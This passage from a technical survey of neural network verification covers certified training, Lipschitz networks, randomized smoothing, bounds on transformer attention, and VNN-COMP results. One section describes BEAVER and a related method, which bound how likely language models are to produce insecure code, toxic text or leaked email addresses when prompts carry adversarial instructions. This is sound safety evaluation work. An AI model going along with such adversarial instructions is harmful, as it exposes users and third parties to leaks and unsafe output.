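| CROWN-IBP | 76.3 / 60.9 | 52.5 / 34.4 | 30.8 / 22.2 |
| SABR | 80.2 / 64.4 | 54.9 / 35.0 | 40.6 / 28.9 |
| MTL-IBP | 79.9 / 64.5 | 54.2 / 35.3 | 39.8 / 30.7 |

Ordinary networks classify well over 90 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Certified training lowers this clean accuracy by more than ten points at a perturbation radius of 2/255 and by about forty at 8/255. The loss is small on MNIST, where a well-tuned IBP network had 98.5 per cent clean accuracy and 94 per cent certified accuracy at a radius of 0.3.

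At 2/255, some of the trade-offs are favourable. Another SABR network reached 82 per cent clean accuracy and 64.1 per cent certified accuracy, gaining almost two points of clean accuracy while losing a third of a point of certified accuracy. Careful tuning also showed that earlier comparisons had been unfair to the older methods. The original CROWN-IBP network had 71.5 per cent clean and 54 per cent certified accuracy, about five to six points below the tuned version. At 8/255, all four methods certify 34 to 35 per cent, and plain intervals do as well as the later methods. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at this radius has stalled.

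Even these numbers are somewhat too favorable, because Kaulen and colleagues tuned on the test images. This is common in the field, and they did it to make their results comparable with earlier ones. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a separate validation set, the trade-offs were almost always worse. Results also varied by up to half a point between repeated runs, more than the difference between SABR and MTL-IBP at 2/255.

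Better verifiers can't recover much of the lost accuracy on networks trained this way. In one set of tests reported by Balauca and colleagues, a seven-layer IBP network had a certified accuracy of 55.99 per cent at 2/255 and withstood attacks on 56.10 per cent of the images, so a perfect verifier could have added at most 0.11 points. Kaulen and colleagues likewise found that cutting the time limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image left the best trade-offs unchanged. The shorter limit reduced the total verification time for the MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 from 1,311 hours to 208. They recommend that future work aim for networks that are quick to verify.

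### Networks with a limited slope

For ℓ2 changes, one can avoid a separate verifier altogether by building a network with a small Lipschitz constant L. Moving the input by δ then moves the vector of scores by at most L times the length of δ. A certified radius follows in three steps:

1. Let m be the score of the winning class minus the next highest score at x.
2. If the score vector moves a distance D, the difference between two of its entries changes by at most √2·D. The worst case is one score falling by D/√2 while the other rises by D/√2.
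3. Since D is at most L times the length of δ, every margin stays positive as long as √2·L·‖δ‖ is less than m.

The prediction therefore can't change within the radius

r = m / (√2·L).

Running the network once gives m, and L is known in advance, so the certificate needs almost no extra computation. As Brau and colleagues point out, the certificate shows that the prediction is stable, not that it is correct. A network that misclassifies x by a large margin also gets a large radius, so certified accuracy counts only correctly classified images.

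With a single score whose sign decides the class, the √2 disappears and the radius is the size of the score divided by L. In the running example, the first layer's weights stretch every direction by √2, the ReLUs never increase distances, and adding the two outputs stretches by at most √2, so multiplying these factors gives L = 2. If the class is "high" when y is above 1, the score is y − 1. At (1, 0) the score is 1 and the certified radius is 0.5, which is exactly the distance to the decision boundary at (0.5, 0). At (−1, 0) the score is −1 and the certified radius is again 0.5, but the boundary is 1.41 away. The radius is too small there because the formula uses the steepest slope everywhere, while the network is flat near (−1, 0).

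Multiplying the layers' constants can also greatly overestimate L. If one layer stretches x1 by 10 and shrinks x2 to a tenth, and the next layer does the opposite, the pair leaves every input unchanged. Its Lipschitz constant is therefore 1, but the product of the layers' constants is 100, which would make certified radii 100 times smaller than the true constant allows.

Orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length, avoid the problem because there is no stretching to overestimate. Keeping the matrices orthogonal during training takes a lot of computation, and most earlier networks of this kind had at most 32 million parameters. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) updates each matrix by multiplying it by a small rotation. It approximates the rotation with a few matrix products and corrects the accumulated error once per pass through the data.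 To mix neighbouring positions in an image, it replaces convolutions with shifts, which need no parameters. A convolution filter applied to one channel preserves all distances only if it has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1, so such a filter can only shift the image and perhaps flip its sign.

This design scaled to between 1 and 2 billion parameters. On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues report certified accuracy up to 8 per cent higher than earlier Lipschitz networks at an ℓ2 radius of 1, and accuracy kept improving as the models grew. Limiting the slope still prevents the network from giving large margins to both of two images that lie close together but belong to different classes. Hu and colleagues observe that earlier Lipschitz networks often failed to fit even CIFAR-100, and that their accuracy fell markedly on ImageNet.

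### Certifying by adding noise

Randomized smoothing gives any classifier a limited slope by averaging it. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, classifies many noisy copies of the image and returns the most common answer. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy of x gets the winning label, and let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so that Φ⁻¹(0.975) is about 1.96. However irregular the original classifier is, Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of ℓ2 distance. The winning label keeps its majority while p exceeds one half, where Φ⁻¹(p) is zero. The same reasoning as for Lipschitz networks then gives the radius that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter derived in 2019:

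r = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

No computer can evaluate p exactly for a large network, so the verifier estimates it by sampling. Suppose σ = 0.5 and 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies get the winning label. Then p is at least 0.989 with 99.9 per cent confidence, which gives a certified radius of about 1.15. If p were known to be exactly 0.99, the radius would be 1.16.

The number of copies needed grows quickly with the radius. At the same confidence level, 100,000 copies that all agree show only that p is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. Reaching 5σ would take about 24 million copies, all in agreement. At 1,000 images per second, 100,000 copies take 100 seconds, while a Lipschitz network needs a single pass. A larger σ also extends the radius, but the network then has to recognise noisier images, so clean accuracy falls.

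The guarantee differs from a deterministic one in two ways. Each certificate here has at most a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, because an unlucky sample can make p look too large. An attacker who chooses the image before the noise is drawn can't raise that chance. The certificate also applies to the smoothed classifier, not the network inside it, so the deployed system has to add noise and count votes for every prediction.

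### Comparing ℓ2 and ℓ∞ scores

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) ranks smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the leading methods for ℓ2 changes. Their scores aren't directly comparable with ℓ∞ scores, because in d dimensions the corners of an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε lie at an ℓ2 distance of ε√d from its centre. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an ℓ2 certificate must have a radius of 0.43 to cover every ℓ∞ change of 2/255, and 1.74 to cover changes of 8/255. Smoothing can certify the smaller radius, and the paper credits earlier work with leading ℓ∞ results obtained by this conversion.

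The conversion becomes impractical for larger images. An ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so covering an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 would take an ℓ2 radius of 12. With 100,000 samples, that requires a σ above 3 on pixel values that run from 0 to 1, which would obscure the picture. Several groups showed in 2020 that other kinds of noise don't help. If a certificate uses only how often the model predicts each label under noise, the ℓ∞ radius it can prove shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of input values.

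Smoothing was certifying ImageNet models at ℓ2 radii years before deterministic methods did well there. Cohen and colleagues certified 49 per cent of test images at a radius of 0.5 in 2019. Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71 per cent in 2022 by using a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove the noise before classifying. LipNeXt's certificates at a radius of 1 are deterministic, so they are not interchangeable with these smoothing certificates, whatever the scores. Spread evenly over an ImageNet picture, a change of size 1 moves each value by only 0.0026, about two thirds of one step on the usual 0 to 255 brightness scale.

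## Can transformers and language models be certified?

The verifiers described so far are designed for networks in which each layer multiplies its input by fixed weights and then applies a simple function to each number. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, don't fit this pattern because they compute some of their weights from the input.

A transformer splits its input into tokens (words, word fragments or patches of an image) and represents each token as a vector. An attention head updates one token's vector with information from the others:

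1. Multiply that token's vector by a weight matrix to get a query q. Multiply every token's vector by two other matrices to get its key kj and its value vj.
2. Give each token the score sj = q·kj/√d, where d is the length of these query and key vectors.
3. Turn the scores into weights with softmax, aj = exp(sj)/(exp(s1) + … + exp(sn)). The weights are positive and add up to 1.
4. Output the weighted average a1·v1 + … + an·vn.

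If the input can vary, steps 2 and 4 each multiply two uncertain quantities. Softmax makes every weight depend on every score. A transformer also normalises its vectors at each layer, and a language model has a dozen or more such layers.

### Multiplying two uncertain numbers

Suppose an attention score is the product of the running example's pre-activations, w = z1·z2. Both pre-activations lie in [−2, 2], so multiplying their endpoints gives the bounds [−4, 4] for w. The true range is [−1, 1], because w = (x1 + x2)(x1 − x2) = x1² − x2².

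Linear verifiers often use McCormick's inequalities instead, the same four that the second-order cone relaxation applies to its chosen products. If a lies in [la, ua] and b lies in [lb, ub], the product w = ab satisfies

w ≥ la·b + lb·a − la·lb
w ≥ ua·b + ub·a − ua·ub
w ≤ ua·b + lb·a − ua·lb
w ≤ la·b + ub·a − la·ub

The first is (a − la)(b − lb) ≥ 0 rearranged, and the other three follow in the same way. With limits of ±2, the four inequalities become

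4|x1| − 4 ≤ w ≤ 4 − 4|x2|.

At the input (1, 1), both bounds equal the true product, 0. At (0, 0), they are −4 and 4, so the overall range is no tighter than with intervals. But the bounds are still functions of x1 and x2, so they can cancel against other terms later. The largest error is a quarter of the product of the two interval widths, so halving both intervals divides this error by four.

Polynomial zonotopes can represent the product exactly. With x1 = e1 and x2 = e2, the product is e1² − e2², which has range [−1, 1] because each square lies between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues used their constrained version of this shape, discussed earlier, to prove that an attention head gives its largest weight to the same token throughout an input set. The proof needs no relaxation of softmax, because the token with the highest score always gets the largest weight. In the first layer of a small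 transformer, they certified as many cases as sampling and attacks had failed to refute, at all six radii. CROWN certified about 28 percentage points fewer on average.

### Weights that must add up to one

Suppose an attention head has four tokens, each weight lies between 0.15 and 0.35, and every token's value is 10. The weights sum to 1, so the output is always 10. Interval arithmetic only bounds it between 6 and 14, because it allows all four weights to be 0.15 at once, or all four to be 0.35.

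The same error can hide which token gets the most attention. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, three weights lie in [0.5, 0.7], [0.3, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.4]. The first two intervals touch, so comparing them doesn't prove that the first weight is larger. But attention weights must add up to 1, and the three lower limits add up to exactly 1, so the weights can only be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, go further and compute the exact minimum of a softmax average when each score can lie anywhere in its own interval. Consider three tokens with values 0, 1 and 4, and let every score range from 0 to 0.69, so that exp(s) ranges from 1 to 2. Raising a token's score pulls the average towards that token's value. The lowest average therefore comes from raising the scores of the tokens with low values and lowering the rest, which leaves only four candidates:

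| Tokens with the highest score | exp(s) for each token | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1 | 1.67 |
| First | 2, 1, 1 | 1.25 |
| First two | 2, 2, 1 | 1.20 |
| All | 2, 2, 2 | 1.67 |

The minimum is 1.2. Interval arithmetic, using only the range of each weight (0.2 to 0.5), gives a lower bound of 1.0. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 raises the bound to 1.1. For n tokens, the method sorts the values and checks n + 1 candidates instead of all 2ⁿ combinations of extreme scores.

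Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi combined this step with CROWN, which supplies the score intervals and lower bounds on the values. They tested the combination on image classifiers with a single attention layer, allowing every pixel to change by up to ε.

| Task | ε | CROWN | With Vertex-Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0 or 1, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| MNIST, 0 or 1, 49 tokens | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
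| MNIST, ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, full block | 0.02 | 5.6% | 14.0% |
| CIFAR-10 in greyscale, full block | 0.01 | 0.4% | 2.6% |

The MNIST rows give shares of correctly classified images, while the last two rows give shares of all images. A full block adds the feed-forward layers that follow attention in a real transformer. These models had low clean accuracy, at 71 per cent on Fashion-MNIST and 35 per cent on CIFAR-10.

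In one comparison on a small attention block, Vertex-Softmax certified 62.5 per cent of cases and took less than a tenth of a second, while a branch-and-bound verifier with ten minutes per case certified 50 per cent. It did worse than α-CROWN on a block with a residual connection, where tuning the slopes helped more. None of the models had layer normalisation or more than one block.

No method given only the score intervals and the coefficients can produce a better bound. But separate intervals don't capture any link between the scores. If the two scores are z1 and z2 from the running example, the first weight depends only on z1 − z2 = 2·x2, so it lies between 0.12 and 0.88. Using separate intervals for the scores widens this range to 0.02 to 0.98.

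### Scores and values that change together

A token's score and value come from the same vector, so they can't vary independently. For example, an attention head might have two tokens, one with score t and value 1 − t and the other with score and value 0. If t lies between −0.2 and 0.2, the output is at most 0.54, reached at t = −0.2. A verifier that bounds score and value separately combines the weight at t = 0.2 with the value at t = −0.2 and gets an upper bound of 0.66.

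The excess of 0.12 is slightly more than the output's whole range, from 0.44 to 0.54. Shrinking the input set doesn't reduce the excess much relative to that range. With t between −0.02 and 0.02, the output moves by 0.010 and the excess is also about 0.010.

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) removes this kind of error with a semidefinite program. The program's matrix contains the changes to every token's vector, the attention weights and all the products between them. To describe softmax, the program also uses the logarithm t of each weight a. The curve a = exp(t) isn't a convex set, so an exponential cone constraint enforces a ≥ exp(t) exactly and a chord bounds a from above, much as in the triangle relaxation. The weights must also add up to 1. On a two-token example of the kind above, the program finds the exact maximum. In general, its error shrinks with the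 square of the radius, while the output's movement shrinks only in proportion to the radius, so the bound becomes nearly exact for small changes.

Ataei tested the program on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter language model from 2019, using five short prompts. For each head, the program certified a limit on the output in one direction when each token's normalised vector could move within an ℓ2 ball whose radius was a small fraction of the vector's length. The table gives the median gap between the certified limit and the largest output that a search found, as a fraction of the output's range of movement. The simpler method bounds scores and values separately.

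| Radius | Simpler method | Conic program |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20.5% | 0.9% |
| 0.5% | 23.3% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 32.2% | 13.5% |
| 2% | 34.9% | 21.2% |

The program gave tighter bounds than CROWN and α-CROWN on every head, usually by a factor of four to twenty. It took a median of 22 seconds per head on five tokens and 382 seconds on thirteen. At the thirteen-token rate, bounding all 144 heads once would take about 15 hours, and the resulting bounds would still apply to each head separately without certifying the whole model.

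Some of the difficulty is unavoidable. Ataei proves that certifying one attention head is NP-hard even when there are just two tokens, their vectors vary in boxes and one token supplies the query. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always get within 1/200 of the output's range when the tokens' score can move by between 1.12 and 2. GPT-2's scores are very sensitive, and at a radius of 1 per cent most heads were already in the region where every method tends to give loose bounds.

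The product of query and key causes this hardness, not softmax. When the query is fixed, a verifier can quickly compute the exact maximum of the weighted average. Multiplying through by the softmax denominator shows that the average can exceed a number λ exactly when the sum of exp(sj)·(vj − λ) can be positive, where vj is token j's value in the chosen direction. Each term depends on only one token, so the verifier can maximise the terms separately and then search for the largest λ that the average can reach. This took a median of 0.13 seconds per GPT-2 head.

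### Layer normalisation and depth

Layer normalisation takes the d numbers in a token's vector, subtracts their mean, divides by their standard deviation, and rescales them with learned constants. The variance, whose square root is the standard deviation, is an average of d squares. If the vector moves within an ℓ2 ball of radius ρ, the squares of all the changes add up to at most ρ², so they contribute at most ρ²/d to the variance. A verifier that bounds each square separately allows every coordinate to change by nearly ρ at once. Ataei calculates that this overestimates the contribution by a factor of d − 1, which is 767 for GPT-2 small. SDP-CROWN exploits the same difference between a box and a ball for ReLU layers.

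Normalisation also helps certification by limiting the size of its outputs. Before the rescaling, the d numbers have a mean of 0 and their squares add up to at most d, so none can be larger than √(d − 1), or about 28 for GPT-2 small. Zhang and colleagues use this limit, which holds however loose the bounds from earlier layers are.

Depth is harder to handle because polynomial zonotopes gain terms so quickly that carrying all of them through a pretrained transformer becomes infeasible after about one layer. For later layers, Zhang and colleagues replace everything before the layer with its linear approximation at the actual input, plus a remainder to cover the approximation's error. They derive a guaranteed bound on this remainder from Lipschitz constants, but their experiments use a smaller estimate from random samples, multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5 for BERT-tiny (a very small language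 model) and 2 for GPT-2.

Relying on a sampled estimate weakens the results considerably, because a sample can miss the largest error. The certificates for deeper layers and whole models are therefore not proofs in the sense used for CROWN or branch and bound, although a search over 450 cases found no counterexample. The first-layer results don't have this problem. On a four-layer test model, the sampled estimate was at most 1.33 per cent of the guaranteed limit, so using the guaranteed limit would make the remainder dozens of times larger.

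One of those first-layer results concerns two GPT-2 heads that earlier research had classified as duplicate-token heads, which attend from a repeated word to its earlier occurrence. Zhang and colleagues used 60 prompts with a repeated name and let every number in every token's embedding vector change by up to 0.0005. They certified that the most-attended token stays the same on all 60 prompts for one head, but on only one for the other. At 0.001 the first head still passed on 95 per cent of the prompts, and at 0.002 both failed. On GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters, the method certified 41 per cent of cases, while sampling and attacks found no violation in 91 per cent. Each case took about 45 minutes.

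Andric (2025), in *BlockCert*, approaches depth by checking one block at a time. Suppose someone replaces each block of a transformer with a substitute whose output differs by at most εi for every possible input, and suppose block i and its substitute have a Lipschitz constant of at most Li. Then the final outputs differ by at most

the sum over all blocks i of εi × (the product of Lj for all later blocks j).

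Andric formally proved this theorem in Lean, but how useful it is depends on the Lipschitz constants. TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, has 22 blocks. If every εi were 0.01, the limit would be 0.22 with Lipschitz constants of 1 and about 42,000 with constants of 2.

For TinyLlama, neither of the theorem's conditions is proven. Andric assumes the Lipschitz condition for whole blocks and measures the errors on a set of prompts, so a new prompt could produce a larger error. BlockCert's "certificate" for a block is a file with the measured errors and cryptographic hashes, which lets others repeat the measurement. A block typically qualifies if the substitute closely reproduces its output on 94 per cent of tokens and passes a similar test of the model's prediction loss.

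The substitutes are also of limited interest because in these experiments they contain exact copies of the original weights. The small remaining errors come from numerical differences between two implementations of the same calculation. On difficult prompts, the rebuilt TinyLlama's perplexity (a measure of how well it predicts text) differed from the original's by only about 0.00006. This is good evidence that the reimplementation works on those prompts, but it doesn't show what TinyLlama will do on others.

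### A small ball contains only one sentence

For images, an ℓ∞ ball is a reasonable set of inputs, since every point in it is a slightly altered picture. But text consists of separate tokens, and most vectors near a word's embedding don't belong to any word.

Zhang and colleagues found that their radii of 0.001 and 0.002 were between 3 and 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest real token. A ball of either radius therefore contains no sentence other than the original.

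A larger ball may contain words with different or opposite meanings, since words used in similar contexts, such as "good" and "bad", often have similar embeddings. It also leaves out any paraphrase with a different number of tokens. A certificate for a ball can still provide some information about how sensitive the network is, but it doesn't prove that the model treats sentences with the same meaning alike.

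One alternative is to list the allowed substitutions for each word. If a sentence has 20 words and each has 10 acceptable versions, there are 10²⁰ possible sentences. For a single attention head, Ataei's exact method finds the worst one by computing only about 2,000 scores, because it fixes each version of the query in turn and treats the other tokens separately. This works directly in the first layer, but in later layers each token's vector depends on the whole sentence, so the choices are no longer independent.

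Another option is to enclose several paraphrases in one shape. Zhang and colleagues tried this on two attention heads in BERT-tiny's first layer, using sets of five paraphrases. With a small ball around each sentence, both heads passed every test. Over the paraphrase sets, one head kept the same most-attended token in 43 to 57 per cent of cases, and the other in 0 to 57 per cent. The shape also contains mixtures of the paraphrases that aren't real text, which may make some heads look less stable than they are. Someone also has to choose which paraphrases to include.

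### Bounding the answers to one prompt

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token and samples one, usually many times in a row. For one prompt, we can therefore ask how likely the model is to give an answer that breaks a rule. The verifier can answer this without relaxing the network, because it can run the model itself and read off the exact next-token probabilities.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes guaranteed bounds on this probability. The user supplies a prompt and a deterministic program that checks whether a finished answer is acceptable. BEAVER then builds a tree of possible answers, always extending the most likely unfinished one.

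Suppose the prompt asks for someone's email address. The first run of the model gives "No" a probability of 0.6, "Sure" 0.3 and everything else 0.1. A second run shows that the answer ends after "No" with probability 0.9, so the probability of an acceptable answer is at least 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Further runs show that "Sure" leads to a leaked address with probability 0.8, so the probability of a violation is at least 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The probability of an acceptable answer therefore lies between 0.54 and 0.76. Each further run can only narrow this range, so the user can stop at any time, as with branch and bound. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order resolves all answers above a given probability in fewer runs.

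The experiments tested five open models on 300 prompts per task. Most prompts paired a request with an adversarial instruction meant to provoke bad behaviour. A prompt counts as risky if the model's chance of an acceptable answer is provably below 90 per cent, and as safe if it is provably at least 90 per cent. The table lists the number of risky, safe and undecided prompts.

| Model | Insecure code | Toxic text |
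|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

Each prompt took about two minutes. Running 32 prompts at once finished a task in under 25 minutes on one large GPU, or two GPUs for the 70-billion-parameter model. On toxic text, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a verifier that collects random answers, with less than a quarter of the model runs. Random sampling wastes effort by repeating the same likely answers.

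Model size has little effect on this method beyond the time each run takes. Answer length matters much more, because the number of possible continuations grows exponentially with it. The experiments limited answers to a sentence or two (32 tokens, or 16 for email addresses). The guarantee covers only the exact prompt, the standard sampling temperature of 1, and the rule as the checking program defines it. For toxic text, that program is another neural network, so a toxic answer it fails to detect counts as acceptable.

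Sampling prompts can extend the result to a larger set. Wadhwa and colleagues drew their 300 prompts at random from a defined collection of requests and adversarial instructions. They conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that at least 42 per cent of the collection makes each model risky on the email task. This bound doesn't carry over to ordinary use.

They also applied BEAVER to reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before answering. For each of many sampled chains, BEAVER bounded the probabilities of the answers that could follow. In one model, 22 per cent of the chains that drafted secure code led to a certifiably risky answer, and in another, 49 per cent did, so checking the chains alone would have missed these cases.

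*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on very rare harmful answers. If 1,000 random answers contain no harmful one, standard statistics give 99 per cent confidence that the probability of harm is below about 0.53 per cent, but no lower limit above zero. To find a lower limit, Nazeri and colleagues search the tree for harmful answers. They compare the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless examples, and push its activations towards the harmful side while choosing which branches to explore. They then use the original model, without the push, to calculate the true probability of each harmful answer found. The sum of these probabilities is a guaranteed lower limit on the probability of harm. If the push goes in the wrong direction, the search finds less and the limit is weaker but still valid.

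This method can prove that a prompt is dangerous but never that it is safe, because the unexplored branches might contain more harmful answers. In a later revision of their paper, Wadhwa and colleagues report that their own implementation of the method certified fewer risky prompts than BEAVER with the same budget.

Neither method can cover all prompts by brute force. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, point out that a verifier limited to observing a model's answers may have to try every input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens. They propose approximating the transformer with a weighted automaton, a much simpler finite-state machine that existing verification tools can analyse. So far their construction applies to one-layer transformers. It also needs a table with a row for every string up to a chosen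 length, which would mean 2.5 billion rows for strings of two tokens.

### Proofs that use an explanation of the model

Covering every input without running the model on each one requires some knowledge of how the model works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turn such knowledge into proofs of average accuracy. They trained small transformers to find the largest number in a short list. With 64 possible numbers and lists of four, brute force gives the exact accuracy but requires running the model about 17 million times.

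A shorter proof can use the fact that the model attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. The proof groups lists that share a few features, such as the largest and second-largest numbers, and bounds the worst case in each group instead of checking every list. This takes far less computation, but the proven accuracy is lower than the true accuracy. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs needed a better understanding of the model, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds.

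In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) later applied the idea to small networks trained to combine permutations of five objects. Their proof took about a third as long as brute force and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks they trained.

These tasks have a finite list of inputs and a known right answer for each, neither of which is true of ordinary language. The parts of a model that an explanation leaves out also weaken the proofs. These parts often look like small random noise whose effects mostly cancel on a typical input. Without a description of the noise, a proof has to assume that all the errors push in the same direction, so the bound gets looser with every component. Gross and colleagues identify this as a key obstacle to using the approach on larger models.

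## What has been certified so far, and can the verdicts be trusted?

VNN-COMP, a yearly competition in which the organisers run every tool on the same problems, provides the fullest public record of what verifiers can do. Research papers usually test a method on networks that its inventors chose. Competing teams also propose many of the VNN-COMP problems, but they must fix their tools' settings before the organisers publish the final test sets, and they lose many points for wrong answers.

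### The rules and the scores

An instance consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. Related instances form a benchmark, and their time limits can total at most six hours, so a benchmark with 200 instances allows an average of 108 seconds each. Every team picks one of three cloud machines of equal cost. In 2025, α,β-CROWN ran on one with a 24-gigabyte GPU.

A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, earns nothing for a timeout or an "unknown", and loses 150 points for an incorrect result. If one tool reports a proof and another reports a counterexample, the second tool has to produce the counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it. The best tool on each benchmark scores 100, and the others score in proportion to their points.

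*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* gives these results for the regular track, which had 16 benchmarks and therefore a maximum score of 1,600:

| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,493 | 1,082 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,382 | 1,055 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,074 | 1,018 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 926 | 946 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 747 | 354 |
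| nnenum | 740.3 | 810 | 786 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,122 | 317 |

α,β-CROWN decided 2,575 of about 2,700 instances, or 95 per cent. That doesn't mean that it certified 95 per cent, since 42 per cent of its verdicts were counterexamples. Another 1,080 instances, both proofs and counterexamples, came from a single benchmark with very small networks. Nearly all of the 124 undecided instances were image classification problems.

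α,β-CROWN won again in July 2026, when thirteen tools took part. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, place Vibecheck, a tool from Stony Brook University that was not in the 2025 ranking, second. PyRAT came third and NeuralSAT fourth.

### Why parameter counts mislead

The next table shows α,β-CROWN's 2025 results on eight benchmarks. Three of them come from a second, "extended" track for problems that fewer than half of the teams voted for.

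| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov stability | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 30 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| MetaRoom (camera movement) | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | 94 | 5 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
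| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 15 | 17 | 0 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

VGG16 has about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, yet α,β-CROWN decided every instance for both. It left more than a third of the vision transformer instances undecided, although those networks are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG16.

A network with many parameters isn't necessarily hard to verify, because linear bounds pass through a weight matrix without approximation. In VGG16, the matrix after the last convolution contains about 103 million of the network's 138 million parameters. Multiplying by this matrix takes time and memory but doesn't loosen the bounds. The bounds loosen at unstable neurons and other nonlinear steps, and the number of unstable neurons depends on how far the allowed inputs can move the values inside the network.

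The VGG16 specifications range from a change to one pixel to small changes to the whole image. VGG16's first layer has 64 filters, each covering 3 × 3 pixels, so changing one pixel can affect at most 9 positions per filter, or 576 of the layer's 3.2 million neurons. The effect then spreads in later layers. nnenum decided 15 of the 18 instances without a GPU.

The lattice networks have only two inputs, so a verifier can cut the input square into small pieces. Five of the seven tools decided all 32 instances, even though the largest networks have tens of millions of parameters.

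MetaRoom lets thousands of inputs vary, but only slightly. Its specifications describe how an image of a room changes when the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by about 0.00025 degrees. Each pixel therefore has a narrow range, and most neurons stay stable. The result is weak evidence about how a model would behave on a robot whose camera moves by centimetres.

The most direct evidence about unstable neurons comes from a benchmark called Relusplitter. Its designers took problems from earlier competitions and rewrote the networks so that they compute the same outputs with more unstable neurons. One can see how this is possible with a stable neuron whose value z lies between 1 and 3. It satisfies

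z = 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z),

and both of the new ReLUs are unstable. The function hasn't changed, but at z = 2 the triangle relaxation now allows any value from 1.5 to 2.5. α,β-CROWN decided 78 per cent of the Relusplitter instances, PyRAT 35 per cent and nnenum 11 per cent. Some of the original problems came from ACAS Xu, where nnenum had decided everything.

An unstable neuron also adds work each time the verifier splits. Zhou and colleagues put a full update of the bounds at 10 seconds per case for a network with about 6,200 hidden neurons, of which 800 to 1,600 are unstable.

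For the vision transformers, each of the 3,072 pixel values can change by 1/255, and the network multiplies uncertain quantities together and applies softmax. The designers had to shrink these transformers to two or three layers and replace layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which is a fixed linear step after training. Accuracy on unperturbed images is only about 60 per cent.

The solve rates also depend on how the designers selected the instances. For the transformers, they removed images that a simple CROWN-like method could already verify and images for which a strong attack found a counterexample. The 62.5 per cent that α,β-CROWN proved is therefore a share of the harder images that remained, and the certified accuracy could be higher or lower. The designers also removed instances that were easy to prove from the CIFAR-100 set. Because of this selection, the table is not a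 reliable ranking of architectures by difficulty.

### ACAS Xu and the sentence classifier

Verifiers have become much faster on ACAS Xu, a fixed benchmark that applies four properties to all 45 networks and six more to one network each, for a total of 186 instances. When Katz and colleagues introduced the properties in 2017, running times ranged from seconds to days, and some instances never finished. In 2025, three tools decided every instance within the 116-second limit. On many instances, α,β-CROWN took about 8 seconds, including 6 seconds of start-up time, and nnenum often took less than 2 seconds on a CPU.

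The 47 counterexamples are also useful. Each is an input for which a network gives advice that its specification forbids, and an engineer can examine it.

safeNLP is the competition's only language benchmark. Its designers want a chatbot to recognise when a user asks whether it is human, and when a user asks a medical question. They take a sentence from one of these groups and create variants of it by changing letters and words or by asking a language model for paraphrases. A separate model, Sentence-BERT, turns the variants into vectors, which the classifier receives as 30 numbers. The specification requires the classifier to give the right answer everywhere in the smallest box around these vectors.

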